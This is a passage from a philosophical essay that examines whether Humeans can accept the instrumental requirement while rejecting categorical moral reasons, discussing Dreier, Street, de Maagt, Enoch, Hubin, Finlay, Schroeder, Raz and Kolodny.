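Jollimore tests Dreier's reasoning by applying it to belief, where rules of inference are indispensable in just the same way. We could not give the Tortoise a reason to believe anything. Now take a young-earth creationist who reasons impeccably. A geologist shows him measurements that date a rock to three billion years ago. He agrees that she has reported the measurements correctly but does not accept that such measurements are any guide to age. *Modus ponens* cannot help her, because he lacks the premise she needs. Trust in scientific evidence, unlike *modus ponens*, is something a person can do without and still be open to reasons for belief. So if Dreier's argument were sound, a parallel argument should show that the measurements give the creationist no reason to change his mind until someone connects them with what he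 already believes. Hardly anyone would accept that. (Error theorists about reasons for belief would deny that he has such a reason, but not because rules of inference are indispensable.)

Jollimore thinks it would be a stretch to call the creationist irrational, since it must be possible, at least in principle, to doubt rationally whether the sciences provide compelling evidence. He thinks "unreasonable" may be fair, and suggests that we could think of someone who rejects moral reasons in the same way. This gives up some of what rationalists wanted, since Carl would not count as irrational, though he would still be ignoring good reasons.

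Jollimore also observes that purely formal methods work only when people have something to apply them to. Nobody can get a belief from *modus ponens* alone, so we need some other way of arriving at our starting beliefs. Means-end reasoning likewise needs ends to work on, and the rule doesn't determine where they should come from or whether they can be mistaken. A Humean may say that the two cases differ because we can check our starting beliefs against the world through perception, whereas there is nothing to check our ends against. He may be right, but this is close to Mackie's old complaint that there are no values for people to detect, and the example of Ann adds nothing to it.

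Dreier's test also may not pick out the right rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two other forms of practical incoherence: intending two things that one believes one cannot do together, and refusing to intend what one believes one ought to do. Neither fault closes a person off from reasons as Ann's does. Someone who ignores her own conclusions about what she ought to do could be cured by a desire to act on them, provided that she takes the means to her ends. So by Dreier's test she can demand a further reason before she stops ignoring them. Yet she looks about as incoherent as Nora, with or without that desire. A Humean can object to conflicting intentions because at least one of them is bound to fail, which defeats the agent's own purposes. It is harder to say this about a woman who believes that she ought to visit her aunt but neither wants nor intends to. Dreier could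 add her fault to the list without letting in any requirement about which ends to have, but he would need a basis other than the regress.

Others have drawn different lessons from the Tortoise. Korsgaard (2009) uses him against realists, who hold that there are facts about what we ought to do. Someone can accept as a fact that she ought to take the means and still ask why she should apply this fact to her actions, and adding a second fact, that she should apply the first, will not help. This problem, if it is one, arises for moral facts as much as for instrumental ones. Realists can answer that anyone who asks why she should apply normative facts in general has not understood what they are. Brunero (2005) argues against both Dreier and Railton, and proposes that the regress arises because instrumental rationality involves a higher-order commitment to combine willing an end with taking the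 necessary means. A commitment about how to treat one's ends is not one of those ends, which would explain why giving Ann another desire could not work. This would not rule out her having other commitments of this kind.

### Who can use the difference

Dreier answers the rationalists' charge that Humeans have no principled reason for stopping at one categorical norm. The means/ends rule differs in principle from the rule about promises, because a desire to keep promises can lead Carl to keep them, but a desire to follow the means/ends rule cannot lead Ann to follow it. A Humean can therefore accept the means/ends rule without a further reason and still ask for a reason to accept moral requirements. This gives him a possible ground for rejecting P4. He could even keep P4, because he now dismisses moral requirements for being both categorical and dispensable, not *merely* for being categorical.

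He may add that the burden of proof lies with those who believe in categorical reasons. Cullity and Gaut place it there because everyone agrees that a rational person takes the means to her ends, and any further requirement needs an argument. Hampton, Korsgaard and others have tried to provide one, so appealing to the burden of proof does not settle much.

How much the difference matters also depends on why the Humean objected to categorical requirements. If he objected that nobody can answer the question "Why should I?", Dreier has explained why the question is idle when Ann asks it about taking the means but fair when Carl asks it about his promises. If he objected, as Mackie did, that authority over people regardless of what they want would be too strange to exist, Dreier helps him much less. The means/ends rule is supposed to have that kind of authority over Ann, and the authority is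 no less strange just because she cannot do without it.

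## Street on coherence as part of valuing

Sharon Street has an answer, which Dreier lacks, to Mackie's worry about strange authority. She thinks taking the means to something is part of valuing it, so the instrumental requirement gets its authority from the agent's own values and needs no external rule. If Ann knows that only a sheet will save her tomatoes and is wholly indifferent to fetching one, Street would say that Ann doesn't value the tomatoes' survival, even if she says she does.

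Street calls her view Humean constructivism. Constructivists think there are truths about what people have reason to do, and that these truths depend on the standpoint of people who already value things. Korsgaard is also a constructivist, but she believes that moral requirements follow from the standpoint of any agent. Street denies this, and in *Practical Reason Not as Such* Walden quotes her as saying that no substantive moral conclusions follow from normative judgement as such. On her view, what a person has reason to do depends on the values they happen to start with.

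### What valuing involves

In *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), Street takes valuing something to be, roughly, judging that one has reason to promote it, which is different from desiring it. *Constructivism about Reasons Part 3* (2010), a blog post about the paper, illustrates the difference with a man who will die unless his leg is amputated. He can desire both to live and to keep the leg. But if he values his life, he has a reason to have the operation, whether or not he knows it.

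Street's main example is a trip to Rome. Selim Berker sets out her reasoning in steps in *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a seminar handout:

1. If a woman judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, judges that a plane is the only way to do so, and attends to the matter in full awareness, then she judges that she has a reason to get on a plane.
2. So if a plane really is the only way, then by her own lights she has a reason to get on one, even if she hasn't realised it.
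3. So the judgement that she has this reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements.
4. So she has a reason to get on a plane.

Street regards step 1 as a truth about the concept of valuing. Suppose the woman, thinking clearly, says that she absolutely must get to Rome, that only a plane will get her there, and that she has no reason whatever to board one. We would conclude that she doesn't really think she must get to Rome, not that she is mistaken about planes. Mistakes become possible at step 2, because people overlook things. If she wrongly believes the train will do, she has gone wrong by a standard she set herself.

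The same reasoning covers other kinds of coherence. *Constructivism and the Normativity of Practical Reason*, an Edinburgh dissertation on Street and other constructivists, gives the example of someone who judges that he ought to attend a friend's birthday, and so can't also judge that he ought to be at the cinema at the same time. Street can therefore explain the rule against conflicting commitments in the same way she explains the instrumental requirement, whereas Dreier's regress could not explain that rule.

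Berker grants steps 1 to 3 as conceptual truths, but he thinks step 4 needs a further assumption. To show this, he rewrites the argument with two people. Suppose Tom judges that Beth has conclusive reason to get to Rome, and a plane is the only way to get there. Then, from Tom's point of view, Beth has a reason to get on a plane. It doesn't follow that she actually has one, since Tom may be wrong about what she should do. The argument therefore needs to explain why this would follow when the judgement is Beth's own.

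Street answers that we are asking about Beth's reasons, and that Beth is in an important sense to be identified with her strongest and most central values. Street needs this idea anyway to deal with conflicts between a person's judgements. In another of Berker's examples, Beth thinks she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chili in front of her and conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life, but she has a fatal peanut allergy and doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts. Street says that the deeper judgement wins, so Beth should leave the chili. Berker doesn't dispute this verdict, but he points out that nobody could reach it just by thinking about what counts as valuing, because the claim that a person's deepest values determine her reasons is itself a substantive view about reasons.

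He seems to be right. A realist, who believes that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes, can agree that a cruel man has a reason to buy a whip *by his own lights* while denying that he has any reason to buy one. This realist may be mistaken, but he isn't confused about what valuing is.

Street has a separate argument against realism in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Natural selection has shaped what human beings value. If there were truths about value independent of our attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence if selection had pushed us towards them. Realists could reply that it was no coincidence, because grasping these truths helped our ancestors survive. Street thinks a better biological explanation is that certain attitudes helped them survive whether or not those attitudes were true. If this argument works, Street can take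 step 4, but her case for the authority of the instrumental requirement then depends partly on an argument about evolution.

It is also unclear whom Street's account covers. The woman in step 1 cannot think that she has *no reason at all* to take the plane. But Nora, who won't book her filling, may admit that she has a reason to book and still not book, and the man on the hotel windowsill may admit that he has a reason to jump and still not jump. Their fault lies in what they intend, while Street's example is about what people judge. Wallace's man in search of rum is a harder case for her. He intends to get some while thinking he shouldn't, so it is doubtful that he values getting it in her sense, yet the instrumental principle applies to him.

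One could make the same sort of claim about intentions. James Skidmore imagines a man who says he is spending the weekend at the ocean. The man knows the last bus leaves in an hour and knows of no other way to get there. He hates buses and won't take this one, but he still looks forward to the beach. Skidmore finds him unintelligible as someone pursuing an end. Most people would probably agree and say he is daydreaming.

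But the man on the windowsill is in much the same position, and if he doesn't really intend to live, then nobody can knowingly violate the instrumental principle. Korsgaard's account of willing faced the same difficulty. *Constructivism and the Normativity of Practical Reason* accepts a version of it on Street's behalf. Someone who knowingly ignores what a judgement commits him to does not really hold the judgement, and only people who fail to notice the commitment are making errors. This view therefore can't count Nora's case as a mistake.

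It would be more plausible to claim that nobody could have ends without *generally* being disposed to take the means to them. But this looser claim, like Korsgaard's argument about people who never follow through, doesn't explain what is wrong with a single lapse.

### Caligula's coherence

Street's best-known illustration of how little valuing requires is an ideally coherent Caligula, a figure she borrows from Gibbard and discusses in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). He values torturing people above everything else, finds his victims efficiently, and makes no errors about the facts or about what his values commit him to. On Street's view, he makes no mistake by his own standards, and no other standard determines what he has reason to do, so he has most reason to torture people.

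Many readers will take this as a refutation of her theory. Street responds by asking what such a person would really have to be like. She does the same with a hedonist invented by Derek Parfit, who cares about pleasure and pain in the ordinary way but is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He will happily schedule an agonising operation for a Tuesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post criticising Street's paper, reports her account of one version of the case, in which his preferences change at midnight and he bitterly regrets the appointment. His earlier selves are then plotting to make his Tuesday self suffer. We can easily find fault with that man without supposing that he has missed a truth about Tuesdays.

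A similar point applies to Caligula. The historical emperor, murdered by his own guards in AD 41, almost certainly wasn't coherent. Real torturers usually love somebody, want to be admired, or fear revenge, and these attitudes give them reasons to stop. Street's Caligula either has no such attitudes or has none that ever conflict with torture. He is hardly recognisable as a human being (the description might fit a machine better), so intuitions about cruel people may be a poor guide to him.

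Street can also say a good deal against him. A reader commenting on exapologist (2013), in *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home*, reports that she separates moral reasons from a person's overall reasons, so she can call the torture immoral. Since other people's reasons depend on their own values, most of them have excellent reasons to lock him up. The only criticism she can't make is that he is ignoring reasons he has, which is the criticism rationalists most want to make.

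The case of Caligula shows how Street can answer P4. Her test for whether a requirement binds everyone who values anything is whether complying with it is part of what valuing is. The instrumental requirement passes, because we can't coherently describe someone who values getting to Rome, sees clearly that she must fly to get there, and yet sees no reason at all to fly. "Do not torture" fails, because we can coherently describe Caligula. Like Dreier, Street can therefore say that she doesn't dismiss moral requirements merely for being categorical. She dismisses them because someone can value things without accepting them.

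How good this answer is depends on who is pressing P4. Korsgaard holds that valuing anything commits a person to valuing humanity, so a coherent Caligula, if possible, is a direct counterexample. A realist doesn't claim that morality is part of valuing, so he can agree that Caligula is possible and perfectly coherent, but add that Caligula is blind to the best reasons. The test doesn't count against the realist unless Street can first show that reasons come only from valuing.

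Walden thinks Street and Korsgaard both overlook features of our psychology that lie between practical reason as such and a person's particular values. For example, when somebody insults Igor, he challenges the man to a duel, and his attitudes and beliefs only partly explain why. Such features might be a source of requirements for people like Igor, but they would not help a defender of P4, because the requirements need not apply to every agent.

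### Means that every end needs

In *Coming to Terms with Contingency* (2012), Street attacks Kantian claims of the form "If you are an agent, you must value your humanity." She thinks the "must" can be read in two ways. It may mean that every agent has a reason to value humanity that is independent of anyone's attitudes, which is a form of realism that Kantian constructivists reject. Or the claim may be like "To be a parent, one needs to have children", which is true by definition and gives nobody a reason to do anything.

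De Maagt (2019), in *Why Humean constructivists should become Kantian constructivists*, replies that Street has overlooked a further possibility, and that her own acceptance of the instrumental principle commits her to it. The argument follows Alan Gewirth, an American philosopher who tried in *Reason and Morality* (1978) to derive moral rights from features that all actions share. It goes like this:

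- An agent has a reason to take the necessary means to her ends, or else to give up those ends.
- Some means are necessary to any end whatever. Someone who wants to play chess has to be alive, and so does someone who wants to study philosophy or start a family.
- So every agent has a reason to secure those means, whatever her ends are.

De Maagt calls the results categorical instrumental reasons, and they create a dilemma for Street. If she rejects the instrumental principle, she must give up her own theory along with the Kantian one. If she accepts it, she seems to admit reasons that hold for every agent, which Kantians were supposed to be unable to establish.

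De Maagt rightly observes that even someone who commits suicide has to be alive to do it. But as he accepts, this gives her a reason to stay alive only long enough to kill herself. The same is true in less drastic cases. Suppose an old man's one remaining aim is to post a letter forgiving his brother. He has a reason to stay alive until he posts it. After that, his survival serves none of his ends, so the instrumental principle gives him no reason to walk home rather than lie down in the snow.

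Some ends don't even require any further action from the person who has them. Suppose a woman has signed a will leaving her house to her niece, and her only remaining aim is for the niece to have it soon. Her own survival is an obstacle to that. People must be alive to act, but some of their ends can be achieved after they die, because things they have already done can bring those ends about.

A further problem is that a person can satisfy the instrumental principle by giving up an end. If she can do this with any one of her ends, it seems she could do it with all of them. De Maagt could reply that she would then no longer be an agent, but the principle does not require anyone to remain an agent.

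Most people have ends that stretch years ahead, so they have a lasting reason to stay alive, but the reason differs from person to person. Caligula ought to look after his health so that he can go on torturing people. "Everyone has a reason to stay alive" would be true in the way that "every tenant owes rent" is true, where each tenant owes it under his own lease. De Maagt can call such reasons categorical, since they don't depend on *which* ends an agent has. But they do depend on her having ends, and a Humean can accept them because they come from applying the instrumental principle to a fact about what human projects need, which doesn't require a second principle.

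De Maagt suggests that agents need more than to be alive. They also need a certain amount of freedom, and perhaps a state with laws that protect them from being subject to another person's will. These results would be more interesting, but they are also more doubtful, because how much freedom a person needs varies with what she wants to do. Someone who wants to compose poems can do so in prison, while Caligula needs plenty of freedom for himself, which he uses to deprive other people of theirs.

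This leaves the step from valuing one's own agency to valuing everyone else's. Korsgaard admits that her argument about humanity does not establish this step by itself. Gewirth tries to justify it by arguing that being an agent is enough to commit me to valuing the necessary means of my agency. He thinks that if it is enough in my case, it must be enough in every case, so I must value the necessary means of every agent's agency.

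It follows only that every agent is committed to valuing the means of *her own* agency, and Caligula can happily admit that his victims have every reason to run away. De Maagt rightly says that a reason to be alive would be far from trivial if it extended to other people's lives, but morality depends on that extension, and he leaves it to an additional argument.

### Why be an agent?

In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), Enoch objects that nothing of this kind could succeed. He imagines that a Kantian has shown that being an agent requires a commitment to morality, and that a sceptic replies that we may classify her however we like. If she isn't an agent, she is happy to be a "shmagent", which is very much like an agent but lacks that commitment. Enoch compares agency to chess, whose rules give nobody a reason to play.

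Kantians usually answer that people can't opt out of agency the way they can opt out of chess. Anyone who wonders whether to be an agent is already deliberating about what to do, and deciding to stop would itself be an exercise of agency. Enoch rejects this answer because someone who can't leave a game can still play it under protest. For example, a conscript's inability to leave the army doesn't show that he ought to care about winning the war.

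Paakkunainen offers a better reply in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*. She argues that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. Enoch assumes that the authority must come from a reason to be an agent, and it isn't obvious why it must.

Street can use this reply as well as Korsgaard can, but she needs it less. In her terms, Enoch's sceptic is asking why anyone should value anything. Street thinks the sceptic asks this question "from nowhere", because he has set aside all the values that could supply a standard for answering it.

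*Constructivism and the Normativity of Practical Reason* objects that such questions do make sense, giving the example of Derek, a committed neo-Nazi whose beliefs and values form a coherent web. Some of the men he regards as his Aryan brothers violently humiliate him, and he begins to question his deepest convictions. Derek's doubts make sense, but he presumably still minds being humiliated and still thinks that brothers should treat each other better, so he can rely on those values when he examines his politics. He would be a counterexample to Street only if he had no values left, and then it is hard to say what would count as an answer for him.

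Even if Enoch's question is fair, it is a much bigger problem for a Kantian defence of morality than for Street's view. Kantians want moral requirements to apply even to people who would rather they didn't. If they say that Caligula isn't an agent, he can agree to be a shmagent and go on torturing people. Street doesn't aim for this. She can grant that a being who valued nothing would have no reasons, because she never claimed that anyone ought to value things.

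Her defence of the instrumental principle doesn't entirely escape the objection. Leffler (2024), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, applies it to attempts to base means-end coherence itself on the nature of agency. He describes sophisticated shmagents, who never had the relevant feature of agency. Since they were never agents, the Kantian can't accuse them of contradicting themselves by trying to stop being agents.

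Suppose that Ann worries about her tomatoes, is delighted when they ripen and grieves when frost kills them, but these feelings never lead her to think she has any reason to fetch a sheet to cover them. Street has to say that Ann does not value the tomatoes and only "shmalues" them. If so, and if she values nothing else that the sheet would serve, she has no reason to fetch it and is making no mistake. Street has to accept this conclusion to avoid the strange authority that troubled Mackie. Hampton would have considered Ann a clear example of someone making a mistake about means and ends.

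## Views on which there is no instrumental requirement

Street can say that Ann makes no mistake only because, on Street's view, Ann does not really value the tomatoes. A bolder Humean could say that Ann does value them, knows that only a sheet will save them, and still violates no requirement of reason by leaving the sheet in the cupboard, because there is no instrumental requirement. This view denies P1. If it is right, Humeans never accepted a categorical requirement, and rationalists have nothing to compare moral requirements with.

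Several philosophers, including some non-Humeans, deny P1, at least as a claim about what people have real reason to do. The obvious worry is that it is hard to see what is wrong with the man who sings on the windowsill while his hotel burns if reason does not require him to take the means to his ends.

### Hume and the persimmon

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Modern Humeans usually take him to mean that reason's job is to find the means to what people want. Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, thinks the metaphor fits this interpretation badly. Slaves do not make demands on their masters, but reason can make demands on the passions if people who work out that they need some means are irrational unless they intend it.

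Millgram interprets the sentence through the two arguments Hume gives for it. In the first, Hume holds that all reasoning is either mathematical or about matters of fact, and that neither sort can produce a decision to act. In the second, he holds that a belief represents the world and so can be true or false, while a passion, such as a craving for fruit, does not represent anything. Since Hume thinks that reason deals only with truth and falsity, he infers that it can neither oppose nor support a passion. If these arguments are valid, they rule out all practical reasoning, including reasoning from ends to means. Millgram therefore concludes that Hume was a sceptic about practical reason, as Hampton and Korsgaard also believe.

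Hume did not deny that thinking affects what people want. In an example that Millgram adapts from him, a man wants a persimmon, works out that the corner market sells them, and so comes to want to go there. When he realises that the market has no ripe ones, he stops wanting to go. Most people's desires respond to their beliefs in this way, and evolution may explain why, since animals with such desires probably did better than others. But suppose the man knows there is a persimmon on top of the refrigerator, wants it, wants nothing else more, and yet has no inclination to fetch it. On the sceptical reading, he and Ann are unusual but not irrational.

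Defenders of the more familiar reading point out that Hume says only that reason *alone* cannot produce action, which seems to allow that reason and desire can do so together. Millgram replies that nearly all reasoning needs premises, and that on the instrumentalist view desires are among the premises of practical reasoning. So reasoning about means could need a desire, and that would not show that reason "alone" cannot produce action.

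Hume's view is a poor account of what is wrong with people who ignore the means to their ends. He allowed that people call a passion unreasonable when it depends on a mistake, but he thought that, strictly speaking, only the mistaken belief is unreasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a driver who intends to get to Memphis, wrongly believes that he must stay on Interstate 95 north to get there, and intends to stay on it. His intentions fit his beliefs. The man on the windowsill has intentions that do not fit his beliefs, but those beliefs are all true, so Hume can fault only the driver, if he can fault either of them. A sceptic can answer that he never meant to give an account of instrumental rationality, because he does not think there is any such thing.

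That answer would be more persuasive if Hume's arguments for scepticism were better. Millgram concedes that they beg the question, since anyone who believes in practical reasoning will say that Hume has left out a kind of reasoning. Broome, whom Mason quotes, attributes the problem to Hume's assumption that reason is only "the discovery of truth or falsehood". Millgram suggests that Hume found this assumption natural because he thought ideas were rather like pictures, which represent things by resembling them. Few philosophers now hold that theory, so a modern Humean who wants Hume's conclusion needs another argument for it.

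Kieran Setiya rejects the sceptical reading in an essay that Persu, in *Instrumental Rationality and Skepticism*, compares with Hampton's. Elizabeth Radcliffe also rejects it, and Mason describes her case. Suppose a woman feels displeasure at cruelty and so believes that she ought not to be cruel. She works out that talking about her own success will be cruel to a friend, and concludes that she ought to keep quiet. For Radcliffe, this is reasoning about means, and Hume can recognise it as practical because it can affect what the woman does. If she boasts anyway, Radcliffe's Hume would call her less than virtuous but not irrational. So Radcliffe attributes to Hume a theory of means-end reasoning, but not P1, which is about what *reason* requires.

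Dorsey argues against both the sceptical reading and the standard one, on which Hume ties all reasons to the agent's passions. On the standard reading, it is hard to see how Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats when it benefits him, could have any reason to keep his promises. Modern Humeans are usually content to say that he has none.

### Reasons with no reason behind them

Hubin is no sceptic, but he sees that three claims, all of which a Humean might be inclined to accept, seem to lead straight back to scepticism:

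- Practical reason endorses things only because they serve an agent's ends.
- Ends pass on reasons only if there are reasons for the ends.
- Nobody can assess ends, in themselves, as rational or irrational.

Suppose that Nora has a reason to book her filling because it will save her tooth. By the second claim, there must be a reason to save the tooth, and by the first, that reason must come from a further end, such as eating without pain. Eventually we reach an end that Nora values for its own sake. The third claim implies that there is no reason for this end, so there is no reason for any of the steps toward it, including booking the filling.

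A Humean can hardly give up the first claim or the third. Hubin rejects the second. He draws on the philosophy of law to explain how an end can provide reasons without being supported by any.

Legal positivists hold that law is entirely a human product, so they say that a law is valid because people made it in accordance with a more basic law, not because it agrees with some higher moral law. For example, a parking by-law may be valid because a council made it under powers that a statute gave the council. The statute needs a basis too, and this cannot go on forever. Hans Kelsen, an Austrian legal theorist, called the most basic law the *Grundnorm*, or basic norm, and said that we presuppose its validity. Hubin objects that Kelsen assumes what he needed to establish. If the basic norm is valid, something other than a more basic law must have made it valid, and then we can ask why that source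 does not validate ordinary laws directly.

H. L. A. Hart, an English positivist, gave a better answer in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He said that the basic rule is neither valid nor invalid. Officials use it to decide whether other rules are valid, much as the standard metre bar in Paris was used to test whether other things were a metre long. It makes no sense to check the bar against itself and call it correct. The basic rule is part of the law because of a social fact, chiefly that people accept it.

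For Hubin, Nora's valuing a life without toothache is a similar sort of fact, and is neither rational nor irrational. But booking the filling is "rationally advisable" because of how it relates to what she values, and rational advisability consists only in this relation. His account needs no prior rule that everyone ought to pursue what they value.

P1 then loses most of its interest. Hubin says that people trivially ought to take effective means to their ends if "ought" refers to rational advisability, just as valid laws trivially pass the test for validity. If "ought" instead expresses the speaker's own endorsement, he sees no reason to think that people always ought to take the means. Neither reading gives the rationalist a requirement with authority over everyone.

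On Hubin's view, a person can recognise that she has a legal reason to do something and correctly think that reason quite unimportant in deciding what to do. Similarly, to learn that an action is rationally advisable for Nora is to learn how it looks from the perspective of her values. That may matter a great deal to Nora, but Hubin acknowledges that it is not "a simple, unqualified answer" to the question of what to do.

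The comparison with law is imperfect, as Hubin acknowledges. Lawyers use the word "valid" to answer questions that arise within a legal system, whereas people who wonder what they have reason to do often have no system in mind. Hubin says only that *one* use of talk about reasons is to evaluate actions from the agent's own perspective, and that Humeans are trying to explain this use. That modest claim is probably true, but it weakens what Humeans can say against morality. When Hubin tells Carl that keeping his promise is not rationally advisable, he means that keeping it would not serve anything Carl values. A rationalist can agree with that and still think that Carl ought to keep his promise.

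### Finlay's two tests

Finlay attacks P1 more directly. In *Against All Reason?*, he first separates two views that are often held together. The first, which he traces to Hume, is that desires produce "ought" and reasons. The second, instrumentalism, is that people ought always and only to do what best satisfies their desires, and that every "ought" comes from a general norm about means and ends. Finlay accepts the first view but not the norm.

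In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay argues that an instrumental norm must be one that it is reasonable to expect people to follow and possible for them to violate. He examines proposals from Hampton, Korsgaard and the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, and concludes that some formulations meet the first condition and some meet the second, but none meets both.

Some formulations of the instrumental requirement fail. People constantly violate the rule "Take the means that would in fact achieve your ends", but it would be unreasonable to expect someone to follow it when she doesn't know that her gin bottle contains petrol. The rule "Have some motivation towards what you believe to be the means to what you desire" is reasonable, but nobody can violate it if Finlay is right that desiring an end already includes such motivation.

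The principle in P1 seems to pass both tests. The man on the windowsill knows everything he needs to know, so it is reasonable to expect him either to jump or to stop intending to live, and he does neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Finlay among those who think this combination is impossible because nobody can will an end without willing the means. Finlay would have to say that the man does not really intend to live, at least while he is singing.

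This is the least convincing part of Finlay's case. His account of desire requires only a little motivation towards the means, and a man can be slightly motivated to jump without intending to. Depressed and frightened people seem to settle on an end and then fail to intend what they know it requires. Finlay could insist in any single case that the person has given up the end without noticing, and that would be hard to disprove, but it would be surprising if it were true every time.

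Finlay's alternative to the general norm does not depend on his being right about that point. He thinks each requirement to take a means comes from a particular desire. In a summary of one of his papers, Finlay (2022) describes a reason as a fact that explains why an action would be good relative to some end. On this account, "He ought to jump if he is to survive" can be true because jumping is the only way to survive, without any rule that applies to everybody. The end need not be the agent's own, since the conversational context determines which end is relevant. A detective can say what the poisoner ought to do to avoid arrest, or what he ought to do if his victim is to live. For Finlay, both remarks can state reasons, but a reason is important for the poisoner only if it connects with what motivates him.

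### Desires that explain reasons

Hampton would probably have objected that if every desire gives rise to a requirement, there must be a general requirement to satisfy one's desires, from which the particular requirements follow. Schroeder's *Slaves of the Passions* (2007) is largely an answer to objections of this kind. In his main example, the fact that there will be dancing at a party tonight is a reason for Ronnie, who loves dancing, to go, but not for Bradley, who can't stand it.

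Ronnie's desire explains the difference. Schroeder thinks that for the dancing to be a reason for Ronnie just *is* for it to help explain why going to the party would promote something he desires. Ronnie needs no earlier reason behind this one, just as Marcus in Milwaukee did not have to be north of some other place before he could be north of Chicago. This is simpler than the natural explanation, which is that everyone has a reason to do what they want, and Ronnie wants to go to the party. If that were right, Ronnie and Bradley would share a reason that did not depend on their desires, and the rationalist would have her categorical requirement.

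If Schroeder is right, someone with no desires would have no reasons, not even a standing reason to satisfy whatever desires she might acquire. His theory also gives Humeans some justification for treating instrumental reasons as less mysterious than moral ones, which Mackie had largely assumed. Schroeder notes that when a reason depends on an end, the end can always help explain the reason. A reason that everyone has, no matter what they are like, cannot be explained that way.

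The theory implies that people have a great many reasons, including a poisoner's reason to buy arsenic. Schroeder usually replies that very weak reasons do not sound like reasons at all, and he supports this with an example about evidence. If you see Tom leave the library, pull a book from under his shirt and run off cackling, you have a reason to believe that he stole it. Learning that Tom has an identical twin would weaken your reason but not eliminate it, because learning of a third identical brother would weaken it further. Schroeder suggests that reasons that seem to have vanished may only have become very weak. If so, the wickedness of murder could reduce the poisoner's reason almost to nothing without removing it.

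A Humean who uses this reply has to explain why wickedness should have that effect on a man who does not mind being wicked. It would not help to say that a reason is as strong as the desire behind it, since the poisoner may want his victim dead very badly. Schroeder rejects that claim about strength, but he then needs another account of what makes some reasons weightier than others. That is a separate issue from means and ends, so his case against a general instrumental requirement could succeed even if his account of weight failed.

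### Critics who are not Humeans

Raz, who thinks that reasons come from what is valuable, calls instrumental rationality a myth. He accepts that people often have reasons to take means. If it is worth visiting a friend, for example, it is usually worth buying the train ticket. But he denies that merely having an end gives anyone a reason. Someone who sets out to count the blades of grass on the White House lawn does not by doing so acquire a reason to seek security clearance.

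Raz still thinks that something is wrong with people who do not take the means to their ends, but he describes it as a failure to function properly, like poor eyesight. Good eyesight is valuable because it generally helps people, though on a given day there may be nothing worth seeing. Likewise, an agent who functions well generally responds better to reasons. But if a man cannot shake off an intention to kill his boss, nothing is gained on that occasion by his pursuing it efficiently. On this view, P1 describes how people function when they function well, but it gives no one a reason to comply.

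Schroeder doubts that Raz can stop there. If there is any reason to function properly, there is a reason either to take the means to one's ends or to give up those ends. But Raz also holds that a reason to do one thing or another is a reason to do each of them, so he seems to be left with the reasons to take means that he wanted to avoid. He could reply that there is no reason to function properly in such cases, but this is awkward for someone who calls proper functioning an ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects on different grounds that incoherence seems to call for some response. When friends point out to Nora that she will not book the filling she knows she needs, she feels pressure to change something, and people do not usually feel that kind of pressure when told they are short-sighted.

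Kolodny has an explanation of the pressure, but he doubts that people have any reason to be coherent as such, partly because it is hard to say what that reason could be. A reason to believe something is normally evidence that it is true, and a reason to intend something is normally a point in favour of doing it, but a reason for coherence would have to apply to beliefs and intentions together. Coherence also doesn't reliably bring people closer to what they ought to do, since Nora could achieve it by resigning herself to losing the tooth.

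On Kolodny's account, the friends get through to Nora by reminding her of her own belief that she has good reason to change her attitudes in some particular way, perhaps by deciding to book. From her point of view, believing that she has a reason is no different from having one, so the requirement seems to have authority. But her belief may be false, in which case the authority is only apparent.

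Kolodny's account explains Nora's case rather well, but not every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who intends to kill her boss, knows that she ought to give up this intention, and believes that the only way to kill him is to poison the office coffee. She decides to poison the coffee. This goes against her own judgement about her reasons, yet she seems to have satisfied *some* requirement, because her plan now makes sense. Kolodny's account does not explain this impression. That may not matter much, since few people would want her to find the coherence of her plan reassuring.

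Benjamin Kiesewetter, and Kolodny in other work, propose doing without a requirement of coherence. They suggest that whenever someone is incoherent about means and ends, she is already violating some other requirement. Either she ought not to have the end, or she ought not to believe that the means is necessary, or she ought to intend the means. The madman who intends to start a nuclear war but does not intend to press the button is at fault for intending to start the war. The man on the windowsill is at fault for not intending to jump, which he ought to do because his life is worth saving. On this view, we can explain what is wrong in each case without adding that the man's attitudes fail to match.

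The proposal can replace P1 only if *every* case of incoherence involves a fault of this kind. Suppose a shopper needs a can of beans and sees two equally good ones. She decides on the left-hand can and believes she will get it only if she intends to reach past a display, but she does not intend to reach past it. She is permitted to intend to take that can and also permitted not to. So we cannot say that she ought to drop that intention, or that she ought to intend to reach past the display.

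One reply is that her decision makes her reasons favor the left-hand can, so she now ought to do what it takes to get it. Another is that she would do better to intend both to get the can and to reach for it, or to intend neither, even if decisions don't change what she ought to do in that way. As long as she does not intend to reach, she has good evidence that she will not get the can, so intending to get it uses up attention for no purpose. This second reply assumes that people can tell what they do not intend, which is usually true of shoppers but may not be true of everyone.

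A Humean can borrow the structure of Kiesewetter's proposal, although Raz and Kiesewetter do not reject P1 to help Humeans, and a Humean cannot simply adopt their talk of lives worth saving. Humeans can criticise an intention by asking whether carrying it out would serve what the person desires. Only the person's most basic desires are beyond criticism. If a man wants above all to be healthy but intends, out of habit, to have a cigarette, a Humean can say that he ought to give up the intention, and need not say that he ought to find a lighter.

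Humeans could also adopt Wallace's view that the instrumental requirement is really a requirement on belief. They would then not have to accept P1 as a requirement of *practical* reason, but they would still face a requirement that applies to people regardless of what they want.

### What a Humean can say about the hotel fire

A Humean who gives up the instrumental requirement can still criticize the man on the windowsill on several grounds. The man presumably wants to live much more than he wants to finish his song. If Schroeder is right about how desires explain reasons, the man has an excellent reason to jump, and he ignores it. Hubin can add that the man's conduct would defeat his ends even if all his beliefs were true. Hubin calls this "a special kind of practical error" and distinguishes it from mistakes that result from false beliefs. Even Hume could call the man imprudent if, as Radcliffe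 thinks, Hume treated prudence as a virtue and not as a demand of reason.

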